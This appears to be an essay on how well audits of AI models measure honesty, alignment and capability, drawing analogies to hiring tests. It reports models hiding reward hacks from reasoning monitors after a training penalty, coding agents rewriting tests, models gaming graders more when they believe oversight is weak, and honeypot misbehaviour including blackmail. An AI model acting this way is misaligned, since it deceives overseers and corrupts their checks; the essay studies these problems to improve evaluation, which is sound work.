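*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

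If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run was small and was not part of any production model, and features of a solution are only a proxy for hacking. The size of the effect could be quite different in a commercial model.

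The auditor's method became less valid during this run, even though the method itself didn't change. At the start, nearly nine in ten hacks were mentioned in the reasoning, so it was a useful place to look for them. By the end, fewer than two-thirds were. An auditor who had validated the method on the early model could not have detected this decline from the reasoning alone.

Cheng also gives an example of a trait that nobody had tested for. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before there was a benchmark for how well a model can control its written reasoning, so nobody knew how strong this ability was. It was later found to be stronger than in any model current in October 2026. Passing the tests available at release could not have shown that the ability was low.

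### Equal on an index, unequal at work

The third case concerns capability tests, which are easier to check because people can judge finished work. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie for the top score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

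*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance at work. Researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, and tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that two earlier versions scored 166 and 164 overall, but GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

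It is too early to call the index invalid. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65% on real work, about what one would expect from the index. That round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, and the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point gap would be roughly −3 to 37 points.

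A larger test of professional work gave a different ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. Both rankings could be right, because "real work" isn't one construct either. A law firm choosing a model would learn more from testing it on a few dozen of the firm's own past cases than from either ranking.

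### Where the comparison with hiring breaks down

An employer can wait a year and see how much each salesperson sold, but nobody has a comparable record of how honest each model was in use. Users often don't notice when a model deceives them, the worst behaviour may be rare, and people disagree about what counts as dishonesty. If a model flatters a nervous writer, some would call it dishonest and others tactful. Psychologists also argue about how to measure job performance, but some measures of it are clear-cut, such as whether parcels arrive on time.

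There are also far fewer models than employees. If an auditor had honesty scores and good records of deception for 20 models, and the two correlated at 0.50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. Even that interval would be too narrow if several of the models were versions of one another, as they usually are.

In other ways, models are easier to study than people. An auditor can run the same scenario 10,000 times, change one detail and run it again, which would be impossible with job applicants. Developers can also train a flaw into a model on purpose and see whether an audit finds it. Such models are called model organisms, and Kutasov and colleagues mention earlier Anthropic work on auditing them. Auditing them is probably the closest substitute for a criterion-related study, because the researchers know which flaw the audit should find. But a planted flaw may be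 easier to find than one that arises by accident.

The analogy is weakest for tests that measure the harmful act directly. If a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass, an auditor can see from the altered file that it cheated, without a theory of the agent's character. A cheating rate from such a test counts acts that happened, much as a typing test measures a typist's actual typing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes an example, a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

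Generalizing from an audit's results raises the question of construct validity again. The headline of Cawley's article extends a finding about low-stakes cheating to settings where more is at stake. That inference is plausible, but a model might cheat on an exercise because nothing depends on it and behave well when something does. A model might also be more likely to cheat when the stakes are high, since it could have more to gain.

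Experiments can narrow down the explanation. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, examines models that satisfy a grader instead of doing what the user wanted. It reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success influenced whether it did this. That counts against the idea that the model was only following a crude habit. It also means that the rate of this behaviour in an audit depends on how closely the model believes it is supervised, so a test with obvious supervision may give the wrong rate for unsupervised work.

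### Why use imperfect tests?

AI developers have no established alternative to an honesty test they doubt, whereas employers who doubt a hiring game can return to structured interviews, which decades of evidence support. Companies will release models anyway, and a flawed test usually gives them more information than no test.

Bad results are also more informative than good ones. A model that misbehaves in 22% of honeypots has a problem, even if researchers disagree about its nature. Anthropic noticed this problem in the Claude 4 models, the first family whose alignment it assessed during training. The honeypots led to a useful repair before anyone had established exactly what they measured. The researchers traced much of the misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of tool use. Adding tool definitions to existing safety exercises substantially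 reduced the misbehaviour, although the exercises didn't require the tools.

The serious objection is that a good result can do harm if it persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training, testing separately whether the model is capable of the bad behaviour, and examining what the model did as well as what it wrote about its actions. Tests kept out of training also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the best result on such a test, that result will tend to overstate how well the model behaves.

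Developers should also describe results in terms of the behaviour they observed. Others can check a claim such as "it blackmailed someone in 1% of these scenarios", but not "it is 99% aligned". If a model commits no harmful act in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That limit applies only to situations like those in the test. If the true rate were 0.1%, a model that had a million such conversations a day would still cause harm in about 1,000 of them.
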